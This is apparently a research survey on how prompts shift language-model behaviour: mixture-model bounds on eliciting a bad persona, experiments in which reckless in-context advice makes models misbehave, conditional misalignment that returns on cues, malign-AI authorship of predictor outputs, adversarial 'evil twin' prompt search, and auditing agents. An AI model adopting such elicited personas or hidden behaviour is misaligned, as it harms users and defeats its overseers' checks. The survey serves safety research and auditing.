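The required length is short because it depends on the logarithm of 1/a. If each sentence supplies five nats of evidence, training that makes the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/5, or about 1.4 sentences. Five nats are 7.2 bits, and a twenty-token sentence of ordinary prose carries about 60 bits, so only about an eighth of its information has to bear on who is writing.

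Theorem 1 shows only that a suitable prompt exists. Another result in the paper shows that almost all random texts from the bad source work once they are long enough. The length needed depends on how much the evidence varies between texts. With the numbers above, nine sentences are enough for a 90% chance of success at the smallest variation the paper reports, but the guarantee requires about 40 at the largest.

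### What a sentence is worth in samples

A developer might try to filter out the bad source by drawing n replies to each prompt and keeping the best-behaved one. According to Theorem 4, the required prompt length becomes

(1/b) · (log 1/a + log 1/ε + log 4 + log n).

With b = 5, best-of-1,000 forces the attacker to add 6.9/5, or about 1.4, sentences, for a total of 5.7. This assumes a perfect judge of behaviour, so a real filter would do worse. The bound that supports the anchoring argument here limits the developer. Once the context has made good replies rare, best-of-n can raise their probability by a factor of at most n. The attacker can cancel that gain by making good replies n times rarer, which takes (log n)/b more sentences.

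The table works through the case of a = e⁻¹⁸, with each sentence supplying exactly 5 nats of evidence for the bad source.

| Sentences of evidence | Weight of the bad source | Chance that 1,000 samples include the bad source | Chance that 1,000 samples include the good source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000015 | 0.000015 | almost 1 |
| 1 | 0.0000023 | 0.002 | almost 1 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.28 | almost 1 |
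| 3 | 0.05 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 4 | 0.88 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 5 | 0.999 | almost 1 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.999994 | almost 1 | 0.006 |

The third column applies if the selection favours bad outputs, as a flawed score might. With no evidence in the context, about 46 million draws are needed for an even chance of getting at least one output from the bad source. With three sentences of evidence, about 15 are enough. Each sentence reduces the number of draws needed by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and these factors multiply. So if the mixture model is roughly right, limiting the number of draws protects well in a neutral context but hardly at all when someone can add a paragraph to the context.

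The developer can also supply evidence for the good source. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that a protective prompt in the good source's voice increases the length at which an attack is guaranteed to succeed, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. By their estimates, each protective sentence adds two or three sentences to the attack. The model's refusals in a conversation have a similar effect, because they are text that the good source would write. Since better training and protective prompts both make the attack longer, a cap on prompt length could in theory be a safeguard.

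### The experiment on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the bad source from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues made a substitute. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta, on statements that show the opposite of agreeableness. They then had the copy generate texts of increasing length and used them as prompts for the original model.

As the prompts grew, the KL divergence between the copy and the original fell in roughly a straight line for the first three sentences, as the theory predicts. The original's switching point was estimated from the slope and starting point as (log 1/a)/b, or about three sentences. Its replies did shift from agreeable to disagreeable at about that length, and a default protective prompt delayed the shift by about one sentence.

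They repeated the test on the pre-trained model, before any safety training, and found a value of b about five times smaller. They conjecture that training a model on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. In the formula, a fivefold rise in b cancels a fivefold rise in log 1/a. Safety training could therefore make a behaviour far rarer in ordinary use without lengthening the prompt needed to produce it, though the evidence comes from two behaviours in one family of models.

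The experiment's weakness is that it relies on a fine-tuned copy, and fine-tuning may have created a disagreeable writer that was never a component of the original model. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the copy should resemble the true component if the original's training data included similar text. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, and then asked them about other topics. Answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They found no such pattern when they used a prompt to give a model an evil persona. So a fine-tuned copy can differ a good deal from the character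 that a context brings out.

The experiments also use the original chat model in two ways that are hard to reconcile. To estimate b, Wolf and colleagues treated it as the good source, and found that it stayed at least 20 nats a sentence away from the copy at every length they tried. To show the shift, they treated it as the whole mixture, and found that it converged on the copy. The estimates of a and b are therefore only rough. The shift in the replies is better evidence, because it happened in the original model and doesn't depend on what the copy represents.

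### Does the unwanted component exist?

One can always split a distribution into a worse part and a better part, so the mixture formula alone assumes very little. The substantial assumptions are that the worse part stays bad after every prompt, and that its text remains distinguishable from the better part's.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem covers only behaviour that persists like a character or habit, not scattered mistakes, although their abstract refers to "any behavior that has a finite probability". For example, a model might write a harmful sentence one time in a million, at random, whatever came before. Harmful output would be possible in every context, but no prompt would make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it contains no persistently bad source. The probability of a run of ten harmful sentences is 10⁻⁶⁰, so a source that mostly wrote such runs could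 have almost no weight in the model.

The second assumption fails for a bad source that writes exactly like the good one until some rare occasion arises. Its earlier text provides no evidence, so b is close to zero and the formula gives no useful length. A prompt that contained the occasion itself might still bring out the behaviour at once. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes something like this in models that misbehave more broadly after being fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour. Remedies such as mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, can seem to remove the broader misbehaviour, but it returns when the test questions include cues from the original training context.

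There is some direct evidence that models contain lasting, character-like components. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits. In the open model OLMo-3, these directions were present within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Adding them to the activations could still steer the model after all its later training, although that training changed how the traits were expressed. However, the study covered only four traits, and such components may not separate cleanly. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also affected how much anger it attributed to a story. Assuming two sources with a clear boundary between them is a simplification that makes the mathematics easier.

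### Does the evidence add up as the theory requires?

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) later tested the idea of accumulating evidence without having to build a bad component. It used Bayes' rule to predict how the probability of a behaviour rises with the number of examples in the context. The predicted curve depends on the behaviour's initial probability, how well the examples fit the behaviour, and how much the model gains from each example.

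They first trained small models on artificial text drawn in equal shares from five known random processes. The starting probabilities recovered from the fitted curves were roughly equal, as they should have been. They then compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. Instruction training had lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples both versions still came to favour it. One would expect this if safety training mostly changes the starting probability and leaves the bad source's behaviour unchanged.

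The fit doesn't prove that the models use Bayes' rule. On seven real models, an ordinary logistic curve fit about as well, with an average error of 0.160 compared with 0.163 for the Bayesian curve. The Bayesian curve was better at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, but only on the artificial data. Arora and colleagues claim only that real models behave compatibly with Bayesian inference.

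Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how the evidence grows. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example exchanges in which the answers fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and then asked a new yes-or-no question. The probability of the persona's answer stayed low at first, rose steeply and then levelled off. They describe this with

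log odds of the persona = c₀ + g · Nʳ,

where N is the number of examples, c₀ is the log odds with no examples, and g and r are constants fitted to the data, with r below 1. The formula predicted the number of examples at which the persona took over, with a correlation of 0.97 between predicted and observed values.

An exponent below 1 means that each example adds less evidence than the one before, whereas in the simple form of Theorem 1 every sentence adds at least b. This matters for safety training because, if r were ½, doubling the initial log odds against the persona would quadruple the number of examples required. With constant evidence, the number would only double. Wolf and colleagues note that their approach extends to evidence that weakens with length, though it then requires longer prompts. The switch is still sudden, so a developer who tested only short contexts could see almost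 no sign of it. But the experiments covered models of at most nine billion parameters and mostly yes-or-no answers, and they treated each persona as either present or absent.

Open-ended behaviour is a harder test. Earlier work had found that examples of bad advice in one narrow field could make a model give bad answers to unrelated questions. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the harmful text itself causes this. They used sets of eight pieces of reckless advice, about either finance or extreme sports, and presented the same words either as the assistant's own earlier answers or as documents to consult. They then asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions, mostly on other subjects.

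When the advice appeared as the assistant's own answers, the rate of misaligned replies was 30 percentage points higher for finance and 32 points higher for sports. When it appeared in documents, the rate stayed below 1%. An instruction to continue in the same manner raised the rate for the finance documents from 0% to 68%. Such an instruction had no effect when the advice was safe.

This fits the idea of inference about the source, provided that the inference takes into account who seems to have written each part of the context. A careful assistant may well be given reckless documents, so they are weak evidence about the assistant, while its own reckless answers are strong evidence. The number of bad sentences in a context is therefore a poor measure of the evidence for a bad source. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following would explain part of the result equally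 well, since a model told to continue a harmful pattern does harm and one told to continue a safe pattern doesn't.

Other results fit the mixture model less well. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a smaller one, and largely ignored instructions to continue text from a tool. In Gemini, the finance effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, as the model refused more often. Under the mixture model, more text from the bad source should only have strengthened the effect. Perhaps a long run of reckless answers is also evidence that someone is attacking the model, which a mixture of two sources cannot represent. Liu and colleagues also tested two attacks that urged the model to follow the reckless text, each with the finance advice and with the sports advice. The four combinations gave rates between 40% and 56%. A system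 message that labelled the text as untrusted evidence cut all four rates to zero in 105 trials, though nobody had optimised the attacks against that message.

Examples in the context reliably shift small open models' answers to yes-or-no questions. In broad, open-ended behaviour, some recent models shift a great deal and others don't shift measurably. The formula's estimate of four or five sentences is best read as the number needed to shift a susceptible model. The null results don't show that the other models lack a bad component, since these contexts may have been weak evidence for it.

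### When the likeliest author is an AI

A context can point to a dangerous source without containing anything bad. In 2023, researchers examined whether people could safely use a very capable language model as a pure predictor, one that only estimates what text would come next if the context were real. The obvious use is to give it the opening of an excellent piece of research and let it predict the rest. They worried that the better the research, the less likely a human wrote it.

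An exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by top human players in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. A predictor that has learned this will continue a 2022 game of that strength as a computer would. Similarly, if a context implies research beyond what people can do, a good predictor should attribute it to an AI and predict what that AI would write next.

They also reported an example from a version of GPT-3.5. The model wrote a short essay on the future of AI, then completed the phrase "This article was written by" with "an AI writer". When the phrase came straight after the title, the model completed it with the name Sophia. The model's own prose may have served as evidence that the author was an AI. But this was one sample from a model that already had some training as an assistant, and Sophia is also the name of a well-known robot.

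An AI author isn't dangerous in itself. The argument needs the further step that the predictor gives some probability to malign AIs, ones that would write in order to manipulate the reader. Let h be the probability that people produce the text described in the context, and m the probability that a malign AI exists and has arranged for the text to appear. If these are the only explanations, the chance that the predictor is imitating the malign AI is

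m / (m + h).

If m is one in 10,000, the chance is 0.1% for a good but unsurprising paper (h = 0.1) and 99% for a complete solution to a famous problem by next week (h = one in a million). This matters even if the predictor isn't superhuman, because a mediocre imitation of a manipulator is still a bad source of advice.

The weak point is the value of m, which depends on the assumption that a malign AI would want this particular text to exist and could arrange it. In the researchers' strongest version, the AI does so almost whenever it exists. If most malign AIs would have no interest in producing the text, m is much smaller than the probability that such an AI exists. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real model. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because other explanations become relatively more likely for any context that people are unlikely to bring about.

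They advised keeping the conditions plausible. The prompt should ask for work that able people could have produced in the time available, and the demand should stop rising once the answers stop improving, because raising it further only adds risk. The prompt can include details that make human authorship more likely, or describe a world in which AI development has stalled, but an improbable world also makes strange explanations more likely. They also advised against using a predicted year of research as the starting point for predicting another, because a year's progress that appears overnight is less plausible than either year alone. They preferred to split a problem into parts and make several modest requests in parallel.

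The risk comes from text that a person is much less likely to write than an AI is, so low surprisal alone does not make a context plausible in the sense meant here. If a context search scores only output quality, nothing would steer it away from AI-like text, and it might well favour it.

The main objection is that the models people use today are no longer pure predictors. Developers train them to answer as an assistant, often by rewarding good answers, so a request for excellent research is an instruction to the assistant rather than a fragment of a document by an unknown author. The researchers themselves were unsure whether their account holds for models trained on human feedback. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found that models with this later training, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing the text themselves. Such a model treats the next reply as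 written by an AI, namely the Assistant, however good the requested work is.

A context could still change which AI character replies. The argument about malign authors therefore applies most directly to base models. It applies to a chat model only to the extent that a context can displace the Assistant. Eight pieces of bad advice did this in a sizeable share of Gemini's replies, but not in GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

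## Which outputs can a searched prompt reach in practice?

In experiments on small open models, an automatic search often found a prompt of ten tokens or fewer that made a chosen token the most likely to come next. Sometimes the model had previously ranked that token near the bottom. Researchers know much less about how far such searches can control whole passages. Ordinary requests give less control, and often fail to produce even a simple property such as a given degree of formality.

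### Reachable sets

Engineers who design autopilots ask which states an aircraft's controls can bring about. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied this idea to language models. A searcher may put a prompt of at most k tokens before some fixed text x₀, such as the first half of an encyclopedia sentence, and the model then continues the text by greedy decoding. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some permitted prompt makes the model produce it, and the reachable set Rᵏ(x₀) contains all such outputs.

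Nobody can list this set by trying every prompt, since a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens. Bhargava and colleagues therefore define a statistical version. Given a dataset of pairs (x₀, y), a model is k-ε controllable on that dataset if, for a pair drawn at random,

Pr[y is not in Rᵏ(x₀)] ≤ ε.

If a model is controllable with k = 10 and ε = 0.03, prompts of up to ten tokens can produce at least 97% of the targets. The result depends on the dataset, so the same model can be highly controllable for plausible next words and much less controllable for arbitrary ones.

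Researchers usually look for these prompts with token-level search, which repeatedly swaps tokens and does not favour readable text. Schwarzschild and colleagues used it to find their shortest prompts. Bhargava and colleagues note that such searches have made safety-trained models comply with requests they normally refuse. Each success proves that a target is reachable, but the search can miss prompts that work, so the measured rates are lower limits on the share of targets that can be reached.

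### Reaching a single token

Bhargava and colleagues ran these searches on three early open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They first took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and used the token that came next in the text as the target. On every model, the search found a prompt of at most ten tokens that produced the target in more than 97% of cases. This is a fairly easy test, because a good language model already ranks the true next token highly.

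They then took 25 passages and, for each one, the 75 next tokens the model ranked highest. The search reached at least 85% of these on every model, and 89% on Falcon-7b.

The hardest test drew targets uniformly by rank, from the most likely token in the vocabulary to the least likely, so most targets were absurd continuations. On Falcon-7b, the search reached 46% of them. Among the tokens it reached, original rank barely predicted how long the prompt had to be. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the lowest-ranked tokens the most likely.

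The amplification factor here can be large. The last of 65,000 tokens has a probability of at most 1 in 65,000, and usually far less. If a prompt makes that token the most likely, with a probability of, say, 10%, the amplification factor is at least 6,500, and best-of-n would need at least 6,500 draws to match it. The 10% is only an illustration, because the experiment recorded which token ranked first, not its probability. But a low rank in the original context is clearly a poor guide to whether a short prompt can produce the token.

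The search found no prompt that produced the target for more than half of the uniformly drawn targets. Specifying one token takes only 16 bits, and a ten-token prompt can hold 160, so there are more than enough prompts for every token to be reachable. The shortfall therefore comes from the search or from the models themselves. Bhargava and colleagues found a roughly log-linear relationship between prompt length and the share of targets left unreached, but they don't know whether it continues beyond ten tokens.

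All of these experiments stopped after a single output token, but a forged email or a harmful plan is hundreds of tokens long. A prompt that forces one strange word may have little effect on the text after that word. These results show that short prompts can overturn a model's ranking of next tokens, but not that they can produce arbitrary behaviour.

### Unreadable prompts with ordinary outputs

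A search can also target a whole distribution of outputs. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for a different prompt p that would make the model behave as it does with a natural prompt p*. They measured the difference by KL divergence, here the average of log [P(d | p*) / P(d | p)] over outputs d drawn using p*.

They drew 100 outputs d using the natural prompt p* and searched for the prompt p that made those outputs most probable. Apart from sampling error, this is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from p*'s output distribution to p's, because P(d | p*) doesn't depend on p.

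Melamed and colleagues call the resulting prompts evil twins, and they are mostly unreadable. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a KL divergence of 3.7 from the original. They also showed GPT-4 the 100 outputs and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which a reader would consider closer to the original, but its KL divergence was 19.4. Over 100 natural prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's suggestion ended with a lower KL divergence than the suggestion itself in 92% of comparisons. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens did only about as well as GPT-4.

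For comparison, best-of-100 selection moves a distribution by at most 3.6 nats. Replacing one sensible question with another seems to have moved the model's outputs several times further than that, though the comparison is loose because the 3.6 figure averages over the new outputs, while Melamed and colleagues average over the old ones. Much of this movement is presumably harmless variation in wording and emphasis. KL divergence measures only how much the distribution has changed, so new phrasing and a new kind of behaviour can both increase it.

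The twins often worked on models that the search had not used. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins optimised on Vicuna-7B to other models, and had GPT-4 judge how well each response answered the original natural prompt. The response got the top rating for 75 of the twins on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4, 54 on Claude 3 Sonnet and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 on Vicuna-7B itself. Many twins keep a few words of the original, which may partly explain these results, since a capable model, like a human reader, can guess what someone who types "aerate soil" wants to know. In a separate test on Pythia models of different sizes, twins found on large models worked well on smaller ones, but transfer from small models to larger ones was weaker.

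Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tested which tokens mattered in such prompts. They had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token prompts that made it produce exactly the same continuations. The last token of these prompts was nearly always essential, and usually formed a natural pair with the first word of the output. But in 73% of the prompts, at least one token could be removed without changing the output. On average, 2.6 tokens were removed from these prompts.

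Most of the remaining tokens were either fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace, or keywords, which had few substitutes, usually close in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". A prompt that looks like noise can therefore still contain a few recognisable words that indicate its topic. For example, one prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among scraps of punctuation and ended in "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues".

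Melamed and colleagues found that optimised prompts depend on their tokens more than natural prompts do, even on tokens that look meaningless. This contradicts the result from Rakotonirina and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two studies tested tokens differently. Melamed and colleagues replaced each token with one fixed marker for an unknown word, which may itself be disruptive. Rakotonirina and colleagues first removed the useless tokens, then tried 10,000 replacements for each remaining one.

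A strange context can give ordinary outputs. The twin of a question about soil is far less probable as text than the question itself, yet the model's answers stay close to its usual ones. Natural-looking text doesn't guarantee ordinary outputs either, since innocuous trivia can ruin a model's performance.

This makes it hard to check prompts by reading them. Melamed and colleagues warn that someone could build a prompt for harmful text that doesn't look malicious, and they suggest filtering out improbable prompts or paraphrasing them. When they added a penalty for improbable text to their search, the prompts became more readable, but they matched the originals less well than prompts from the unpenalised search in about 70% of comparisons.

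### How long can the target be?

Rakotonirina and colleagues also provide some evidence on outputs longer than one token. Their targets averaged 8.4 tokens and included complete sentences, such as a remark that a film is a mess but worth seeing. Prompts of ten tokens were enough to produce these targets, while shorter prompts usually failed. However, they discarded every failed search, so their 208 successes show that such prompts exist but don't give a success rate. The model had also already written each target after a natural passage of about 39 tokens, so it was a more plausible target than a random sentence.

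A searcher gains little from a ten-token prompt that produces only eight tokens of output. Schwarzschild and colleagues found no better ratio with recent news sentences. Memorised text is the main exception. When they added two optimised tokens to a request for a famous quotation, Llama-2-7B-chat produced one particular quotation of about twenty words.

Exact-match experiments also understate how much a short prompt can change behaviour, because a searcher who wants any output of a certain kind can leave the details to the model.

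### What does the architecture allow?

Theorists have asked whether the design of these models puts any output out of reach for every prompt. Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit for self-attention, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. At each position, a self-attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors contributed by the tokens that the position can draw on. Some of these come from the fixed text x₀ and the rest from the prompt. Compare the output for the fixed text alone with the desired output, and call the part at position i that points at right angles to the desired vector Y⊥ᵢ. The prompt has to cancel that part. The theorem states that the desired output is unreachable with k prompt tokens if, at any position,

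‖Y⊥ᵢ‖ > k · γᵢ,

where the bars denote the vector's length. The number γᵢ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the greatest length a prompt vector can have. A longer prompt can cancel more, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs as k grows.

The limit may be very loose in practice. γᵢ grows exponentially with the product of the sizes of the weights and vectors involved, and when it is large the condition rarely holds. The theorem also covers one layer in isolation, while a language model stacks dozens of layers with other components around each.

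Those other components change the answer. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked whether a network can produce every possible output vector from some input, a property called surjectivity. They show that self-attention alone often cannot, which agrees with there being a limit of some kind. But in modern transformers, each layer first rescales its input to a bounded size and later adds the original input back to its result. If x is the input, N(x) the rescaled version and f the layer's main computation, the output is f(N(x)) + x. They prove that this combination can produce any vector y, in four steps:

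1. N(x) always stays within a bounded region, so f(N(x)) does too. Let M be the greatest length it can have.
2. Producing y means finding an x for which x = y − f(N(x)).
3. The right-hand side never has a length greater than M plus the length of y. It therefore sends every point of a large enough ball to a point in the same ball.
4. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous function from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it is. That point is the required input.

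The argument works for any continuous f, whatever training has done to the weights. It also holds for a stack of such layers, since one can work backwards from the last layer to the first. So every output vector of such a network remains possible after safety training.

This doesn't imply that a typed prompt can produce any text. The proof lets the searcher choose arbitrary input vectors, whereas a user can only choose tokens, each of which has one fixed vector. The proof also takes all the output tokens from a single pass instead of having the model generate them one at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge both limits and say that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks with ordinary prompts. They used input vectors that made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, but the model dates from 2019 and so supplied none of the content.

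They also point out that the searcher must already know the target, which limits the harm when the target is a text. This protection is weaker in robotics, where an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause damage. It is also weaker when the attacker needs to force only a short opening and the model supplies the rest. An opening in which the model agrees to help contains no dangerous information, but it makes a harmful continuation more likely. Control over a few tokens can therefore matter more than the single-token experiments suggest.

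Other theorems concern what a prompt can make a model compute. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) studies prompts made of freely chosen vectors. Its Theorem 1 constructs a transformer with fixed weights that can approximate any function from a broad class, to any chosen accuracy, when given a suitable prompt of this kind. According to *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026), Petrov and colleagues later worked out how fast the approximation improves for a model with a single attention head. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) similarly proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt to act as its program.

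These proofs build their own transformers or choose convenient ones. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that such constructions don't capture the behaviour of the pretrained models people use. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that proving a suitable prefix exists doesn't show that anyone could learn it in practice. The theorems still show that fixing a model's weights doesn't by itself fix its range of behaviour, so any guarantee that outputs stay anchored has to come from the particular weights or from limits on the prompt.

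### What ordinary requests can reach

The evidence looks quite different when people just ask for what they want. In the Apple-led study *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measured whether requests and corrections in a dialogue can give a model's output a chosen property. In their main test, they asked a model for a story with a specified formality between 0 and 1, and a separate classifier scored the result. If the score was wrong, the next message stated the requested and actual values, and the model tried again, for up to five turns.

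A value counts as controllable if the dialogue can reach it from at least 90% of opening messages. Another model wrote the openings, which were unrelated to formality. With a plain request, none of the three models tested (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) was fully controllable within five turns. With five worked examples in the request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the full range, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. The corrections often made a model overshoot, even though they included the exact score it had just received.

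Results on other tasks varied widely, even for the same model. All of the following used five examples:

| Requested property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Not fully controllable | Full range | Full range |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% of the range | 7% of the range | 61% of the range |
| An even or an odd number | Not fully controllable | Fully controllable | Not fully controllable |

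The controllable share of the formality range kept rising with model size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But without examples, even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores chosen at random. These are small models, and the trend suggests that larger ones would do better.

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, reported that barely half of the formality range was controllable after five turns of feedback. This repeats a result from *GenCtrl*, which Amo Alonso co-wrote, for Gemma3-4B prompted without examples. They described the rest of the range as certified to be unreachable, which is easy to misread.

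The certificate is based on sampling. Suppose the possible scores fall into N bins. If a random request lands in a certain bin with probability at least p, then m independent requests all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The probability of missing at least one such bin is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. For ten bins and p = 0.05, 104 requests bring this below 0.05, so we can be 95% confident that they have reached every bin that random requests land in at least 5% of the time. If a bin hasn't appeared, such requests seldom reach it, but a different kind of prompt might reach it easily.

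Cheng and colleagues in effect confirm this. They checked by hand that, for each extreme formality score, 0 and 1, some input produces a story with that score. So some prompt can reach each extreme, even when the usual requests don't reliably get the model there. They state that their guarantees apply only to the chosen distribution of inputs and openings.

Differences in method largely reconcile *GenCtrl* with the results for searched prompts. Bhargava and colleagues looked among all strings of tokens for the best prompt for one passage, and counted success when a chosen token ranked as the most likely next token. Cheng and colleagues drew requests from a template, required success from nearly every opening, and measured a property of the whole text. Asking for a formality of 0.75 also relies on the model interpreting formality as the classifier does, which isn't necessary when a searcher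 can see the classifier's scores.

In the *GenCtrl* failures, the model didn't produce what the user asked for, but what it produced instead may or may not have been typical. A model that fails to write at the requested level of formality may still be easy to push into atypical outputs with an optimised prompt, so poor control through requests isn't evidence of anchoring.

### Using search to audit models

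A search can also look for prompts in ordinary language, rather than gibberish or fixed templates. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes language models, called investigators, that are trained to do this. An auditor specifies a property, such as an exact string or a description of some behaviour, and the investigator writes a single prompt intended to make the target model's response have that property. Success rates were above 80%, higher than those of the other methods compared. The successful prompts were also readable, so a person could see which strategies worked.

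The investigators' success suggests that a search confined to natural language can also find contexts in which a specified output is no longer rare. Developers therefore probably can't restore much of the anchoring argument just by rejecting gibberish prompts. How worrying this is depends on the target outputs, since a prompt can elicit an exact string by supplying most of it.

Investigators in later audits have more tools. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours. The investigator, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, can have another model write varied prompts, run them all on the target, and examine each prompt with its response. The investigator can also give the target raw text to continue, without the usual formatting for system, user and assistant. That removes much of the evidence that the next words belong to the Assistant, so it may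 reveal behaviour that ordinary conversations don't. Other tools examine the target's internal activations. One run may find something that another misses, so the benchmark runs the investigator 16 times for each combination of target and tools.

An audit of this kind is a context search with a protective aim, and its successes are easier to interpret than its failures. If 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a known population all fail to elicit a behaviour, an auditor can put an upper limit on the behaviour's rate in that population. An investigator's failure after 1,000 attempts of its own design gives no such limit, because those attempts aren't a random sample and a better investigator might succeed on its first try.

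Successful searches also need careful interpretation. Jiang and Haghtalab warn against drawing conclusions about a model from its outputs alone when someone has manipulated the inputs far outside normal use. A short, natural prompt that mentions neither the behaviour nor its content is much stronger evidence than one that asks the model to copy the offending text. An auditor should publish the prompt with the finding so that others can judge how much of the behaviour came from the prompt.

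## How do prompt optimisers change behaviour on ordinary tasks?

A prompt optimiser can find a prompt, often in plain English, that makes a model regularly produce a result it hardly ever produced before. The prompt works partly by explaining how to use abilities the model already has, and partly by adding facts the model may have lacked. Developers judge prompt optimisers by task scores, which are a poor measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from its typical behaviour.

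AutoPrompt (2020), one of the earliest prompt optimisers, used gradients to pick trigger tokens that made models such as BERT give the right label. Its prompts were mostly unreadable. APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2022) used a language model to propose plain-language instructions from examples of a task, and kept the ones that scored best. OPRO (2023) gave a model its earlier prompts and their scores so that it could write better ones. In an example in *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), OPRO's successive prompts largely kept the original meaning, and scores rose slowly. DSPy (2023) extended the search to programs that call a model several times, and its later optimiser MIPROv2 searches over instructions and worked examples together.

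### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimiser that learns from written accounts of what went wrong as well as from scores. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. A user supplies a system with one or more prompts, a set of example tasks, a scoring function and a budget of rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. GEPA reserves some of the examples for comparing prompts and learns from the rest. It then works as follows:

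1. The candidate pool starts with only the original system, which GEPA scores on every comparison task.
2. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool. If the system has several prompts, it picks one of them to change, taking them in turn.
3. It runs the candidate on a small batch of learning tasks. It records the model's reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error messages.
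4. A language model reads the current prompt and this record, reflects in writing on which instructions helped or hurt, and drafts a new version of the prompt. This is the mutation.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same small batch. If the average score has risen, the new version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on all the comparison tasks. Otherwise GEPA discards it.
6. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the budget runs out. GEPA then returns the candidate with the highest average score on the comparison tasks.

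In step 2, GEPA chooses a prompt to revise from a Pareto front. It keeps each candidate that has the top score on at least one comparison task, then drops any candidate if another scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It picks at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on more tasks. A prompt that is mediocre on average can still be chosen for revision if it alone solves one hard problem. On four tasks, this rule gained 12.44 points over the original prompts, compared with 6.05 for always revising the current best.

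The example below comes from a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice. The prompt tells the model how to write the second search query after reading a summary of the first results.

| Seed prompt | Optimised prompt, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." | The first search usually covers only one part of the question. Work out what is still missing and search for that, without rephrasing the question. If the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, search for the region. |

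The full optimised prompt is about a page long. Most of it describes a strategy that the model could presumably have followed already if the seed prompt had included it. One of its sample queries, about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, comes from the training data.

### Scores on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to favour the better ones. They applied both methods to the open model Qwen3 8B and used six tests. HotpotQA and HoVer require facts from several documents, IFBench tests precise instruction-following, and PUPA tests whether a system can use an outside model without revealing private details. The other two test mathematics.

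| Task | Original prompts | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| Aggregate | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

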